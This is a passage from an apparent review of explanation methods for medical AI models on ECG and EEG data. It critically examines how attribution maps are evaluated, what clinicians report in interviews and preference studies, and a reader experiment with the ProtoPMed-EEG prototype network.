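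Three of the 13 methods use SIGN, which Gumpfer and colleagues invented. They disclose this and have published the code, so others can repeat the comparison. They argue that coverage of 63.8% and 4.6% cannot both reflect the same network, so at least one method must misrepresent it. The two-input model from the section on computing explanations is a counterexample. Gradient × input gives the ST value 25% of the total and gradient × sign gives it 83%, yet neither method is in error. A cardiologist may have good reason to prefer the SIGN map, but the gap in coverage does not prove that the other map is unfaithful.

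Gumpfer and colleagues state that they measured plausibility and did not test faithfulness. This matters most for LRP with SIGN, their top-ranked method, because LRP maps barely changed when Löffler and colleagues replaced networks' weights with random numbers. Nobody has reported whether LRP with SIGN would still highlight the ST segment of an ECG if the network had not learned to detect ischaemia. In heart ultrasound, *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026) traces the problem to the measure itself, which compares a map with an expert's drawing, and neither depends on the model. A second score, based on blanking out regions, distinguished two networks with similar overlap scores and varied eight times less between training runs.

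Gumpfer and colleagues also explained only correct detections, leaving out false alarms, which clinicians most need explanations to help them catch. They tested one network design on one dataset and included no rhythm disorders. Atrial fibrillation would be hard to add because cutting the recording into single beats removes the irregular spacing that defines it.

### Real signs outside the reference region

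A faithful explanation will fail the test if the network uses a real sign that the guideline omits. For example, Queen's University's teaching page *Analysis and Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram* lists a slightly raised ST segment and an inverted relation between the T wave and the QRS complex as effects of left bundle branch block. A network that relied on the T wave would be using sound evidence, but a map that showed this would score lower because the guideline omits the sign.

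Acute coronary occlusion, a sudden blockage of a heart artery, is a harder case because the guideline is in dispute. About one in three patients with a confirmed occlusion do not meet the ST-elevation criteria when they first arrive. In *TRACE*, Panchumarthi, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a network on ECGs paired with cardiologists' reports and tested it on emergency patients from one American county. The treating teams had sent 78.1% of patients with an occlusion and 50.3% of those without one for urgent catheterisation. At the same false-alarm rate, the network found 92.9% of the occlusions.

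The network's saliency maps covered the QRS complex and the T wave as well as the ST segment. Panchumarthi and colleagues take this as evidence that the network detects early changes outside the ST segment, which they say explains its better performance. They may be right, but they made the maps with the plain gradient on a few randomly chosen correct detections, and the plain gradient also scattered relevance along the whole beat in Gumpfer and colleagues' ischaemia network. The maps could therefore look this way because the network uses those early changes or because the method fails to locate the ST segment. To test this, one could replace the ST segment in occlusion beats with a normal one, leave the QRS complex and T wave unchanged, and see whether the network still detects the occlusion.

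### Colouring the input

The studies so far compare explanation methods without changing the ECG. In *Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations*, Hutchinson, Nkgari and Alahmadi (2026) instead changed the image given to the network. The network's task was to recognise a risk of torsades de pointes, a dangerous rhythm associated with a long QT interval (the time from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave). Doctors can judge this risk with the QT nomogram, a chart that sets a limit on the interval for each heart rate. Hutchinson and colleagues drew every heartbeat twice, once as a black trace and once with the area under the QT interval filled in colours that turn warmer as the interval approaches the limit.

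Two copies of the same image network were trained with the same settings and random seed, one on coloured ECG traces and the other on black ones. The training recordings came from 22 healthy volunteers who had taken QT-prolonging drugs or a placebo. Both networks were then tested on 873 people with epilepsy from the UK Biobank, a large health study, 17 of whom were at risk. The AUROC was 0.903 with colour and 0.719 without. The colour network flagged 85 of the 125 at-risk beats and the black-trace network flagged 23, at similar specificities (87.9% and 90.6%). The colour network also raised 983 false alarms, so only about one in thirteen of the beats it flagged was at risk.

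Next they applied eight explanation methods to both networks. Localisation measures how well a map agrees with a mask of the QT region, stability measures how similar the maps remain after slight changes to the input, and faithfulness is based on how much the predicted risk falls after altering the highlighted area. Each cell gives the median for the black trace, then for the coloured one.

| Method | Localisation | Stability | Faithfulness |
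|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 → 0.90 | 0.80 → 0.99 | −0.12 → 0.62 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.69 → 0.80 | 0.60 → 0.74 | 0.01 → 0.63 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.63 → 0.70 | 0.58 → 0.74 | −0.15 → 0.59 |
| Saliency map | 0.70 → 0.81 | 0.53 → 0.70 | 0.02 → 0.63 |
| GradSHAP | 0.87 → 0.91 | 0.81 → 0.92 | −0.05 → 0.62 |
| Occlusion | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.99 → 1.00 | −0.63 → 0.82 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.67 → 0.69 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
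| LRP | 0.83 → 0.74 | 0.01 → 0.01 | −0.19 → 0.52 |

The gain in faithfulness is the least reliable, although it looks the most impressive. If a network gives a beat a low risk to begin with, altering the highlighted area can hardly lower it further, so the score mostly reflects the network's confidence. Faithfulness correlated with predicted risk at 0.91 to 0.96. On the 20 beats that both networks classified correctly, colour's advantage in faithfulness disappeared, and it reversed for three methods. Hutchinson and colleagues report this and withdraw most of the claim. The gains in localisation and stability held up on those beats for six of seven methods.

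The colour fills the QT region, and the mask covers roughly the same region, so a method that highlights conspicuous parts of an image would score better on localisation with colour, whatever the network had learned. The jump in accuracy is also hard to interpret, because the same nomogram sets the colours and determines which beats count as at risk, so the colours nearly reveal the correct label. A drawing of a single beat may not show the heart rate either, in which case the colours carry information that the network trained without colour never received.

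Hutchinson and colleagues accept that the colour network applies clinical knowledge they supplied. They propose, but did not run, a control that replaces the designed colours with arbitrary ones to show whether the medical content matters. They repeated the analysis on recordings from a later visit and got nearly identical results. They describe the 168 people at that visit as different participants in one passage and as largely the same ones in another. If they were largely the same, the later recordings are repeat measurements rather than a replication.

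### Moving attributions onto a model of the heart

CineECG uses a 12-lead ECG to reconstruct the path of the electrical impulse through a three-dimensional model of the heart. In *Validating the Clinical Utility of CineECG 3D Reconstructions through Cross-Modal Feature Attribution*, Dobiczek, Mozolewski and colleagues (2026) asked whether attributions on this path match experts' judgement better than attributions on the leads. They trained one network to separate normal from abnormal ECGs on 8,000 PTB-XL recordings, and another on the paths reconstructed from the same recordings. The ECG network was 83% accurate and the path network 79%.

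Because the ECG network performed better, they tried to reuse its explanations. At each moment, they summed the attributions of the twelve leads and coloured the matching point on the path according to the total. The total doesn't show which lead mattered, and evidence for the abnormality in one lead can cancel evidence against it in another.

Two experts, who saw neither the diagnosis nor the prediction, marked the important stretches in 20 further cases, half of them normal. Dobiczek and colleagues compared these marks with the attributions using the Dice score. This is twice the overlap of two regions divided by the sum of their sizes, and 1 means perfect agreement. Attributions carried over from the ECG network scored 0.56 on the path (95% confidence interval 0.51 to 0.62), and the ordinary attributions on the leads scored 0.47 (0.44 to 0.52). Attributions from the network trained on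 paths scored 0.49.

This is weak evidence for the heart model. The experts marked the leads and the path separately, so the 0.56 and the 0.47 were measured against different annotations. Dobiczek and colleagues also chose the explanation method, score processing and cut-off for "highlighted" that gave the highest Dice score on the same 20 cases, which inflates every result.

They also did not measure the score expected by chance. If the experts marked 39% of the 400 ms window, a map that highlighted all of it would also score 0.56. The path network's attributions had a rank correlation of only 0.03 with the experts' marks and still scored 0.49, which suggests that a map can score close to 0.5 with very little skill.

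On the path, the attributions agreed better with the experts when the diagnoses diverged (0.57) than when they matched (0.50). Dobiczek and colleagues see this as a debugging tool, since the map seems to highlight the disease even when the network misclassifies it. But the finding would be alarming if it held, because a clinician who sees the right region highlighted beside a wrong answer has less reason to doubt the answer. The grouping of cases is also puzzling. An overall score of 0.56 is possible only if at least 15 of the 20 cases count as disagreements, which does not fit a network that is right 83% of the time.

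The individual traces support Gumpfer and colleagues on one point. In a patient with a block in one branch of the left conduction system, the attributions from Integrated Gradients dipped wherever the signal crossed the zero line and stayed faint over the T wave. Dobiczek and colleagues suspect vanishing gradients, but with a flat-line baseline, multiplying by the input would produce the same dips. They consider it an advantage that the path display hides these gaps. This makes the picture easier to read, but the reader can no longer see where the attributions faded.

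### How often cardiology researchers check

A fixed reference region has limits, but it is useful because an explanation method can fail the check, which rarely happens elsewhere in the field. Salih, Boscolo Galazzo and colleagues (2024), in *A review of evaluation approaches for explainable AI with applications in cardiology*, compiled the 213 studies behind the figures that Mozolewski and colleagues cite. They searched four databases up to August 2023 for research that applied explanation methods to heart data, most often ECGs and health records.

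| How the researchers checked the explanation | Studies |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 92 (43%) |
| Against earlier publications | 79 |
| With a computed measure | 27 |
| With clinical experts | 23 |

Salih and colleagues found 121 studies that checked their explanations, some in more than one way. Only one had an explanation that contradicted what was already known. In that study, researchers had trained a network to recognise an inherited long QT syndrome, and Grad-CAM highlighted the QRS complex instead of the T wave. They reported this as a new feature of the disease. It may be one, but without a test of the network itself, it could also be another case of an explanation method tending to highlight the tallest wave.

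The near absence of reported contradictions is better evidence that the checks are lenient than that the explanations are correct. Salih and colleagues warn that researchers who compare their results with the literature can cite only the publications that agree. They also note that a disease such as heart failure has so many contributing factors that two quite different explanations can both match earlier findings. Both problems are much less likely when cardiologists draw a reference region before anyone computes a map.

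Most of the 23 studies did not state how many experts checked the explanations, four relied on a single expert, and only three gave the experts' years of experience. The explanations matched the experts' expectations fully in eleven studies and partly in the other twelve. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence For The Detection and Characterisation of Stage B Heart* (2026), a review of research on heart failure before symptoms appear, still found very few studies with a quantitative evaluation, and none that examined whether explanations differ between patient groups such as men and women.

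Cardiology researchers still evaluate explanations with people more often than the rest of the field does. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) found some form of human evaluation in 128 of 18,254 publications on explainable AI (0.7%), compared with 11% in Salih and colleagues' sample. The two searches used different methods, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

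## What clinicians say in interviews, surveys and preference studies

A cardiologist can draw a reference region on an ECG, but nobody knows where to draw one on an EEG recorded half an hour before a seizure. Researchers therefore have to ask people who know the field whether an explanation of a seizure forecast makes sense. *The goal of explaining black boxes in EEG seizure prediction* (Pinto, Batista and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with ten data scientists and ten clinicians.

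### Explaining seizure forecasts

Pinto and colleagues built three forecasting systems for 40 patients whose epilepsy had not responded to drugs. The simplest was a logistic regression, which adds up a few weighted measurements of the EEG. Another combined 15 support vector machines, an older type of classifier, and the last combined three convolutional networks. They trained separate models for each patient on that patient's first three recorded seizures. On average, the logistic regression predicted 13% of a patient's later seizures, the support vector machines 17% and the networks 4%. None of the systems beat chance in more than seven patients.

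The researchers picked patients with good and bad results and prepared several explanations for each, including SHAP values, counterfactuals and a plot of the predicted risk over time. They showed these to the data scientists first and used the feedback to revise the set for the clinicians, who were neurologists and EEG technicians at an epilepsy centre. The interviewers asked open questions and coded the transcripts for recurring themes.

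The time plots were the most intuitive display. In one of them, the risk climbed steadily after midnight, crossed the alarm threshold too early, and peaked shortly before the seizure. All the interviewees accepted this false alarm, reasoning that the change in the brain might have begun before the period labelled "pre-seizure" in the training data. That may be true, but nobody had tested it, and the same argument could be used to excuse almost any early alarm. The logistic regression behind this plot beat chance in only five of the 40 patients.

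The clinicians were more sceptical about the inputs. In the same patient's model, five of the seven features involved gamma rhythms, the fastest in the EEG. Scalp electrodes pick up gamma activity poorly, so the clinicians suspected artefacts, such as electrical noise from muscles. One said "until proven otherwise, everything is an artefact". The patient might have had muscle jerks before each seizure, which would make the forecasts accurate for a reason unrelated to the recorded brain activity.

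Pinto and colleagues had no video of the patient, which would have been better evidence, so they tested the muscle-jerk hypothesis by retraining the model on one feature at a time. For one of the two test seizures, every frequency band predicted about equally well, as did the variance of the signal. For the other, the models trained on gamma or alpha raised no alarm, and those trained on delta or theta would have raised more false alarms. Because muscle noise appears mainly in the beta and gamma bands, they rejected the hypothesis. The test showed that other bands also carried information before the seizure, but it didn't rule out muscle noise, because a jerk that moves the electrodes can disturb the slow bands too, and the original model may still have relied on muscle noise.

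The explanations also led the clinicians to ask whether the models did well only because a patient's seizures tended to come at the same time of day. To find out, Pinto and colleagues then compared the EEG-based logistic regression with a program that issued a warning around the times of the earlier seizures. The EEG models caught 29% of seizures with 1 hour 32 minutes under warning, while the clock-based program caught 15% with 2 hours 52 minutes.

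Other explanations were less useful. The clinicians found no pattern in the EEG segments that LIME had marked as important to the networks. They judged counterfactuals irrelevant because patients cannot change their brain rhythms at will. No clinician objected that the networks were opaque, and explanations of the simple regression were no more convincing than those of the complex models. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the purpose of explaining such models is to improve them, by generating hypotheses that researchers then try to refute, rather than to justify individual decisions.

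This conclusion fits seizure prediction, where clinicians have no visible warning sign to check an explanation against. The data scientists thought of the period being predicted as a slow transition lasting 30 to 60 minutes, while many clinicians thought of it as a sudden change a few seconds before the seizure. In other tasks, clinicians know what to expect, so an explanation could help them judge a single prediction.

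### Attributions, counterfactuals and rules

Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, compared attributions, counterfactuals and rules as explanations of a model's predictions. They trained an LSTM on 284,302 hospital admissions to predict whether a ward patient would die or need intensive care within 24 hours. The attributions came from Integrated Gradients. The counterfactuals replaced a few of the patient's curves, such as heart rate, with those of other patients until the predicted risk fell below a threshold. The rules came from Anchors, a method that looks for conditions under which the prediction will probably stay the same even if the other inputs change. One rule combined a lactate above 1.4, a heart rate above 92 and two conditions on breathing.

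Thirty-nine nurses and physicians from two American university health systems completed the survey, out of 62 who started it. For each of five synthetic patients, they read a table of measurements and ranked the five features that best indicated the danger. They then saw the three explanations one at a time, in random order. After each, they could change their ranking, and they rated from −2 to +2 how strongly they agreed that the explanation had increased their trust and understanding.

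| Average after each explanation | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increased trust in the prediction | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Increased understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Understood the explanation | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Features changed in the ranking | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Attribution came first on every measure, but its lead on the rating scales was about a fifth of a point. On average, an explanation changed fewer than one of the five ranked features. When participants rated each type again at the end, the differences in trust and understanding were no longer statistically significant, and attribution kept a clear lead only on self-rated influence.

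The design also somewhat favored attribution. The attribution display showed the five highest-scoring features plus any others that appeared in the counterfactual or the rule, so it always contained the most features. Participants were asked to rank features, and a list of scored features is already close to a ranking. The patient table showed only the 13 of 55 inputs that appeared in at least one explanation, so even the participants' first ranking, which was meant to reflect their own opinion, came from a list that the explanation methods had already narrowed.

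Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart-failure nurses and an internist in Germany. Each saw one patient's predicted risk of worsening heart failure, based on seven blood values, with three explanations: a SHAP bar chart, a table of three counterfactuals and a two-condition rule. The prediction came from a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and used single blood tests instead of a time series. Twelve of the 15 ranked SHAP first. Ten ranked the rule last, and the internist said of it, "I already knew that".

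SHAP did best on comprehension and usefulness for action, but 12 people said counterfactuals increased their trust, compared with 11 for SHAP. Six people misread the three counterfactuals as one patient's values over time, and seven were initially unsure what the SHAP values meant.

The explanations in this study differed in format as well as type, appearing as a bar chart, a table of numbers and a line of text. Interviewees praised the bars and colours, so the preference for SHAP partly reflects its visual format.

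*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of five emergency physicians and five infectious-disease specialists from a hospital in Pavia, Italy, who judged whether Covid-19 patients needed a hospital bed. Each received ten real cases, again without time series, with three explanations: SHAP values, a small decision tree that approximates the model near the patient, and a Bayesian network, which represents variables and their dependencies as a diagram. SHAP had the highest ratings for understanding and for help with the decision. The infectious-disease specialists preferred it in 72% of cases, while the emergency physicians preferred it in 44% and the tree in 36%. One emergency physician who thought aloud during the survey said the tree resembled the mental flowcharts that doctors in that department use.

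The clinicians agreed with 86% of the predictions, although Bergomi and colleagues had chosen cases so that half the predictions were wrong. Even if the clinicians accepted all 50 correct predictions, they also accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones. The five cases with correct predictions always came first, which may have built up confidence. A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic, and many of these cases were probably borderline. Because no group saw the predictions without explanations, the study cannot show that the explanations caused the agreement. It does show that clinicians can rate an explanation as helpful for a decision while agreeing with a prediction that contradicts the record.

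### Three pictures of the same scores

*Clinician preferences for explainable AI in critical care* (Xian, Mehandjiev and colleagues, 2026) compared three displays of SHAP values for intensive care patients who might soon need a breathing tube. The model was a random forest, which did slightly better than the deep networks the researchers tried. It used hourly values of ten measurements from patients in MIMIC-III. The first display was a force plot adapted to show time, with arrows for contributions that raise or lower the risk. The second was a bar chart of importance over time, and the third was a heatmap that combined the measured values with their contributions.

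Xian and colleagues recruited 206 clinicians through Prolific, a paid-survey website. They asked for opinions and also tested comprehension, which the other three comparisons did not test. Participants correctly answered 92% of the questions about the force plot, 90% of those about the bar chart and 76% of those about the heatmap. Yet about 55% preferred the heatmap, which also had the highest ratings for usefulness and ease of use. Xian and colleagues attribute this to the heatmap showing trends and model contributions in one place, so that a doctor does not have to combine them mentally. That explanation is sensible, but a hospital that chose by preference alone would pick the display that participants misread most often, although practice might close the gap in comprehension.

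| Study | What it compared | Best understood | Most trusted | Most influential or useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | Attribution, counterfactual, rule | Attribution (ratings) | Attribution (ratings) | Attribution (changed rankings) |
| Haas and colleagues | SHAP, counterfactual, rule | SHAP (comments) | Counterfactual, narrowly (comments) | SHAP (comments) |
| Bergomi and colleagues | SHAP, decision tree, Bayesian network | SHAP (ratings) | – | SHAP (ratings) |
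| Xian and colleagues | Three displays of SHAP values | Force plot (test questions) | – | Heatmap (ratings) |

Across the studies, clinicians found attributions easy to read and differed most in their views on counterfactuals. Pinto's interviewees saw no use for counterfactuals because nobody can edit an EEG. Some of the German cardiologists liked them for planning treatment, since a doctor can act on potassium or haemoglobin. But one cardiologist in the same group feared that a counterfactual with a higher haemoglobin might lead someone to order a blood transfusion, and another pointed out that doctors cannot directly adjust NT-proBNP, a blood marker of heart strain.

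The same warning applies to the bar chart, although its suggestion is less explicit. Clinicians find this type of explanation easiest, but they can easily read too much into it. One cardiologist said of the SHAP display, "I'd factor this into medication dosing". But the proof by Bilodeau and colleagues implies that the sign of a SHAP value does not reliably show whether the predicted risk would fall if the measurement changed slightly, let alone whether changing it would help the patient.

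### ECG readers

People who read ECGs have had automated interpretation for decades, and many distrust it. Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues (2025), in *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation*, interviewed 23 British clinicians, from junior doctors to consultants. Several had learned early in their training to ignore the diagnosis printed at the top of the page. One junior doctor described their terror at seeing "STEMI" (a major heart attack) above a trace in which they could find no sign of one.

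The same clinicians were optimistic about future AI, and most did not mind whether it was explainable as long as its accuracy was guaranteed. But the researchers defined explainability as the ability to follow every step of the algorithm, a much stricter standard than providing a saliency map, and no ECG network has guaranteed accuracy. The interviewees liked the visual aid they were shown, which coloured the QT interval much as Hutchinson and colleagues did for their network. But one doctor worried that highlighting one part of the trace would draw attention away from the rest. Another said that a coloured region "automatically adds weight to whatever conclusion it draws". The doctor meant this as a benefit, but the colouring would add the same weight to a wrong conclusion.

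Allgårdh, Helgesson and Kihlbom (2026), in *Physicians’ perspectives on artificial intelligence in electrocardiography in clinical practice*, found similar views among 12 physicians in Stockholm who read ECGs daily or nearly so. Some wanted to know which part of the ECG a network had used. Others compared the network with the blood test for troponin, a marker of heart damage, which doctors trust without understanding the laboratory machine. The paper attributes both positions to the same informant, and they are compatible, because a doctor may not need to know how a network works but still want to see where in the trace to look. The diagnosis also mattered to one physician, who would accept a bare number for a blood test but wanted firmer evidence for atrial fibrillation, which a reader can check on the trace. None of the 12 had used a deep network for ECGs in practice, so their views are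 about an imagined tool.

Doctors who see actual explanations tend to find them moderately helpful. According to the review *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence*, saliency maps usually reassure doctors but seldom change a patient's treatment. In *UniCoMTE*, Li, Sencan and colleagues (2025) asked medical experts to rate counterfactual ECGs from 1 (misleading) to 5 (very helpful), and the average was 3.69. Ratings were highest for right bundle branch block, at 4.04, and lowest for sinus bradycardia, at 3.11.

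In two of the low-rated cases in that study, both of bradycardia, the experts called the explanation misleading because the heart rate was about 50 beats a minute both before and after the edit. If the edit did change the network's answer, as a counterfactual should, then the network classified a slow heartbeat as normal, and the counterfactual had exposed a fault. Li and colleagues asked whether each explanation made the diagnostic criteria more apparent. This favors plausible explanations, so a faithful explanation of a faulty network will score badly.

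### What clinicians want to know

*What clinicians want* (2019) is an early study of clinicians' general needs for explanation. Tonekaboni, who later led the development of FIT, and colleagues surveyed intensive care and emergency clinicians about when explainability would help them trust a model.

In the most recent study, Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed 2024 interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how to use an output and what to do next within their existing routines, while the AI experts put more emphasis on technical characteristics and performance figures. The clinicians learned about the systems by trying them out and left much of the judgement about whether to trust them to their institutions. They reported little legal or organisational support when a system is wrong or uncertain. Interviews with eight people per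 group in one country cannot show how common these views are, but they help explain why a more detailed saliency map might not satisfy either group.

Other interviews give more detail on what clinicians need to decide "what to do next." The German cardiologists asked for normal ranges beside each value, much as the clinicians who worked on VBridge had asked for a comparison group. They also asked for trends, because a steep rise can matter more than a single high reading. One said that a risk of 83% meant little, but that a tenfold increase would make him phone the patient.

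Clinicians are also short of time. In *An Explainable AI Application (AF’fective) to Support Monitoring of Patients*, a study of a tool for predicting the return of atrial fibrillation after treatment, cardiologists welcomed the explanations, but one said that doctors have little time to look at ECGs and scores in detail. In Brown's survey, 30 of 39 participants wanted only the few most important features. The three ECG practitioners Mozolewski and colleagues interviewed thought that simply marking what mattered was enough for everyday work, and that detailed scores were for investigating unusual patterns.

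Needs also differ by profession. Physicians in Brown's survey considered explanations more important after seeing them, while nurses did not change their view. Jung, Zerlik and colleagues (2026) found in *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians* that intensive care nurses preferred short advice they could act on, while physicians wanted more detail. They therefore designed a display that gives a brief explanation first and a longer one on request. Eight of the German interviewees also suggested a version of this.

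Clinicians want explanations to offer new information but also to match their experience, and this conflict is harder to design around. The Dutch clinicians valued insights they did not already have, and the internist dismissed the two-condition rule because he learned nothing new from it. Yet ten of the German interviewees liked the SHAP chart because it agreed with their own experience. An explanation that always agrees with the doctor is reassuring but adds no information. One that surprises the doctor is either a discovery or a fault, as with the gamma rhythms, and only further tests can show which.

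### How far to trust the answers

Interviews are the best way to learn why a clinician would refuse a system, and they can reveal misunderstandings that ratings hide. Haas and colleagues had people describe aloud what they saw, and so discovered that they were reading the counterfactuals as a time series. Brown's participants only rated their own understanding. They rated the attribution display the easiest to understand. Its scores were rescaled, so that 4.5 meant 4.5 standard deviations above the average score, and they do not add up to the change in risk. The survey could not show whether any participants took 4.5 to mean percentage points.

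Answers to questions about trust are harder to interpret because many surveys show only correct predictions. All five of Brown's patients were at high risk, as the model predicted. *ProtoSSL* (2026), which compared two ECG networks that use prototypes to explain their predictions, limited its 20 cases to ones that both networks had classified correctly, to separate the quality of the explanation from the accuracy of the prediction. This is a reasonable way to compare two explanations, but it cannot show whether either would help a reader notice an error. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 12 cardiologists saw a handful of representative beats. Eleven agreed that reports based on SHAP values increase trust in the heartbeat classifier, and nine would have been comfortable using it as a diagnostic aid.

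Explanations do not always increase clinicians' trust. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust*, a systematic review, found a clear positive link between explanations and trust in four of seven studies of medical images, little or no effect in two, and no clear result in the seventh.

Better evidence comes from a survey that included bad explanations. *Painting the Black Box White* (2023) describes 44 cardiology residents and specialists in Siena, Italy, who read 20 ECGs with advice from a simulated AI. The advice was right 70% of the time. A cardiologist wrote a short reason for each diagnosis, and eight of the 20 reasons were wrong or not fully relevant. The readers believed the AI had produced the reasons. They rated each one for comprehensibility, usefulness and appropriateness, and were told that appropriateness included being correct.

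Readers rated correct and incorrect reasons almost the same, and the difference was not statistically significant. With only 20 reasons, the study could have missed a modest ability to tell them apart, but not a strong one. Less experienced readers gave higher ratings than experts, and their trust in AI rose significantly over the session, while the experts' trust did not. Across all readers, trust at the end correlated strongly (0.71) with how good they had thought the reasons were, though those judgements barely distinguished correct reasons from incorrect ones. People may also misjudge their own behaviour. Nagendran and Festor, who tracked doctors' eyes, found that self-reports were a poor guide to how clinicians interact with AI.

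## Experiments on diagnostic accuracy with explained models

Researchers can give clinicians cases with a known answer and count how many they get right, rather than rely on their opinions of an explanation. Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2024) did this in *Improving Clinician Performance in Classifying EEG Patterns on the Ictal–Interictal Injury Continuum* with ProtoPMed-EEG, a network that explains its reading of an EEG by showing a similar one. Eight clinicians classified 47% of the EEGs correctly on their own and 71% with the network's help. How much of this large gain came from the explanation depends on what the network computes and what the clinicians saw on their screens.

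### Classifying an EEG by resemblance

The network is for intensive care, where doctors monitor the EEGs of patients with reduced consciousness. About 20% of these patients have seizures, and nearly 40% have patterns that resemble seizures but aren't clearly seizures. The network assigns each 50-second segment of EEG to one of six categories. One is seizures, two are sharp discharges at regular intervals, either on one side of the brain (lateralized periodic discharges, or LPDs) or on both, and two are slow rhythmic waves, again on one side or both. The sixth, "other", includes normal EEGs.

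Even specialists disagree about these patterns. In total, 124 raters from 18 centres labelled the 50,697 recordings from 2,711 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital. Two raters gave the same label only 52% of the time, so Barnett and colleagues treated the majority vote as the correct answer.

A prototype network stores real examples from its training data and classifies a new case by its resemblance to them. Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum*, an earlier version of the article, describe the steps in detail. ProtoPMed-EEG begins with layers from SPaRCNet, an older black-box network for the same task. These layers turn each ten-second stretch of EEG into 255 numbers, so a 50-second recording becomes a list of 1,275. The software treats the list as a direction in a space of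 1,275 dimensions and ignores its length, which places every EEG on the surface of a hypersphere. It then takes the cosine of the angle θ between the new EEG and each stored prototype. The cosine is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The score for class c is

score(c) = Σ_j cos θ_j × a(j, c)

where a(j, c) is the affinity of prototype j for class c, a learned weight that says how strongly resemblance to that prototype counts for the class. A final step converts the six scores into probabilities.

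The network has 45 prototypes. Each of the six classes has five, and each of the 15 pairs of classes shares one, for EEGs that lie between two patterns. A prototype's affinity starts at +1 for its own class or classes and at −1 for the rest, and training adjusts these values. Barnett and colleagues chose 45 as a compromise, because with too few prototypes the nearest one may not look much like the patient's EEG, and with too many the network overfits and may store duplicates.

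Early in training, the prototypes are points on the hypersphere that correspond to no patient. At regular intervals, the software moves each one to the position of the most similar EEG among 10,641 recordings that at least 20 experts had labelled. It then adjusts the affinities again. The EEG that a doctor sees as the prototype is therefore the one that the network uses in its calculation.

The screen in the published article shows the three nearest prototypes for an EEG that the network classified as LPD.

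| Prototype | Cosine | Angle | Affinity for LPD | Contribution to the LPD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest | 0.911 | 24° | 0.430 | 0.392 |
| Second nearest | 0.900 | 26° | 0.371 | 0.334 |
| Third nearest | 0.760 | 41° | 0.548 | 0.417 |

Each contribution is the cosine times the affinity (the last product is 0.416 from the rounded figures). The third prototype resembles the patient's EEG least but contributes most, because resemblance to it is stronger evidence for LPD. A doctor who looked only at the closest match would miss the largest of the three contributions. The three add up to 1.143, and the screen does not show what the other 42 prototypes added or subtracted.

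The network also multiplies every cosine by 64, which the screen does not show. This keeps the classes in the same order but greatly enlarges the differences between them. If one class leads another by 0.05 before the multiplication, it leads by 3.2 afterwards and becomes about 25 times as probable. This may be why the network can look more certain than the experts. For one of the four EEGs on the published screen, ten experts had voted for LPD and eight for seizure, while the network gave LPD a probability of 0.97. This example does not fit Barnett and colleagues' statement that the network's probabilities closely match the split in expert votes for EEGs between two classes.

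Barnett and colleagues describe the explanation as having perfect fidelity because the network reaches its answer through the same comparison that it displays. This is true of the last steps, but the first step, which turns the signal into 1,275 numbers, is as opaque as in any other deep network. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that a clinician who is shown a similar old EEG must still infer how much features such as wave height or the gap between peaks count towards the similarity.

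The design did not make the network less accurate, which is a common worry about built-in interpretability. On 35,740 test recordings from 761 patients, its AUROC was 0.91, compared with 0.89 for SPaRCNet. Barnett and colleagues call the improvement statistically significant, but most patients contributed many recordings. When they repeated the comparison on random draws of patients instead of recordings, the prototype network had the higher AUROC in only 77% of the draws. It also used 50 seconds of signal, while SPaRCNet was built for ten. On 1,500 recordings from another hospital, the prototype network's AUROC fell to 0.85.

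### Eight readers and 100 EEGs

Barnett and colleagues invited 13 people to the experiment, and eight completed both stages. They included a nurse, an EEG technician and doctors with training in fields such as neurology and dermatology, but no EEG experts. After reading basic training materials, they classified the same 100 EEGs twice, two weeks apart and in a different order each time, without being told which answers were correct. Five worked alone in the first stage and had the network's help in the second, and three did the reverse.

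All eight readers did better with help, by between 11 and 39 percentage points. The highest score was 82% with help and 56% without. The five who started without help gained 27 points on average, and the three who started with help gained 20. If readers improved with practice, the first group's gain would be inflated and the second's reduced. Averaging the two groups' gains gives 23.5 points, close to the overall gain of 24, so practice probably explains little of the improvement.

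Missed seizures, the errors that matter most in intensive care, also became less frequent. Readers recognised 45% of seizures on their own and 65% with help, and the share they dismissed as "other" fell from 25% to 13%. They took about 25 seconds per EEG on their own and 32 seconds with help.

These figures come from favourable conditions. Barnett and colleagues chose EEGs on which the experts had largely agreed, and included each class equally often. On an ordinary ward, more of the EEGs would be ambiguous and far fewer would show a seizure. The participants were also non-experts, who have the most to gain from any advice. The result is therefore weak evidence of how much the model would help a trained neurologist with a borderline EEG, where a similar past case might be most useful.

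The larger problem is that assisted readers received two kinds of help at once. Alongside the patient's EEG, they saw one similar prototype and a bar chart of the network's probabilities for the six classes. Barnett and colleagues did not test the bar chart without the prototype. A reader who ignored the prototype and picked the class with the tallest bar would also have improved, and we cannot distinguish that reader from one who studied the prototype carefully. The article also does not report the network's accuracy on the 100 EEGs. If the network was right on 85 of them, copying all its answers would have given a higher score than any of the eight readers achieved.

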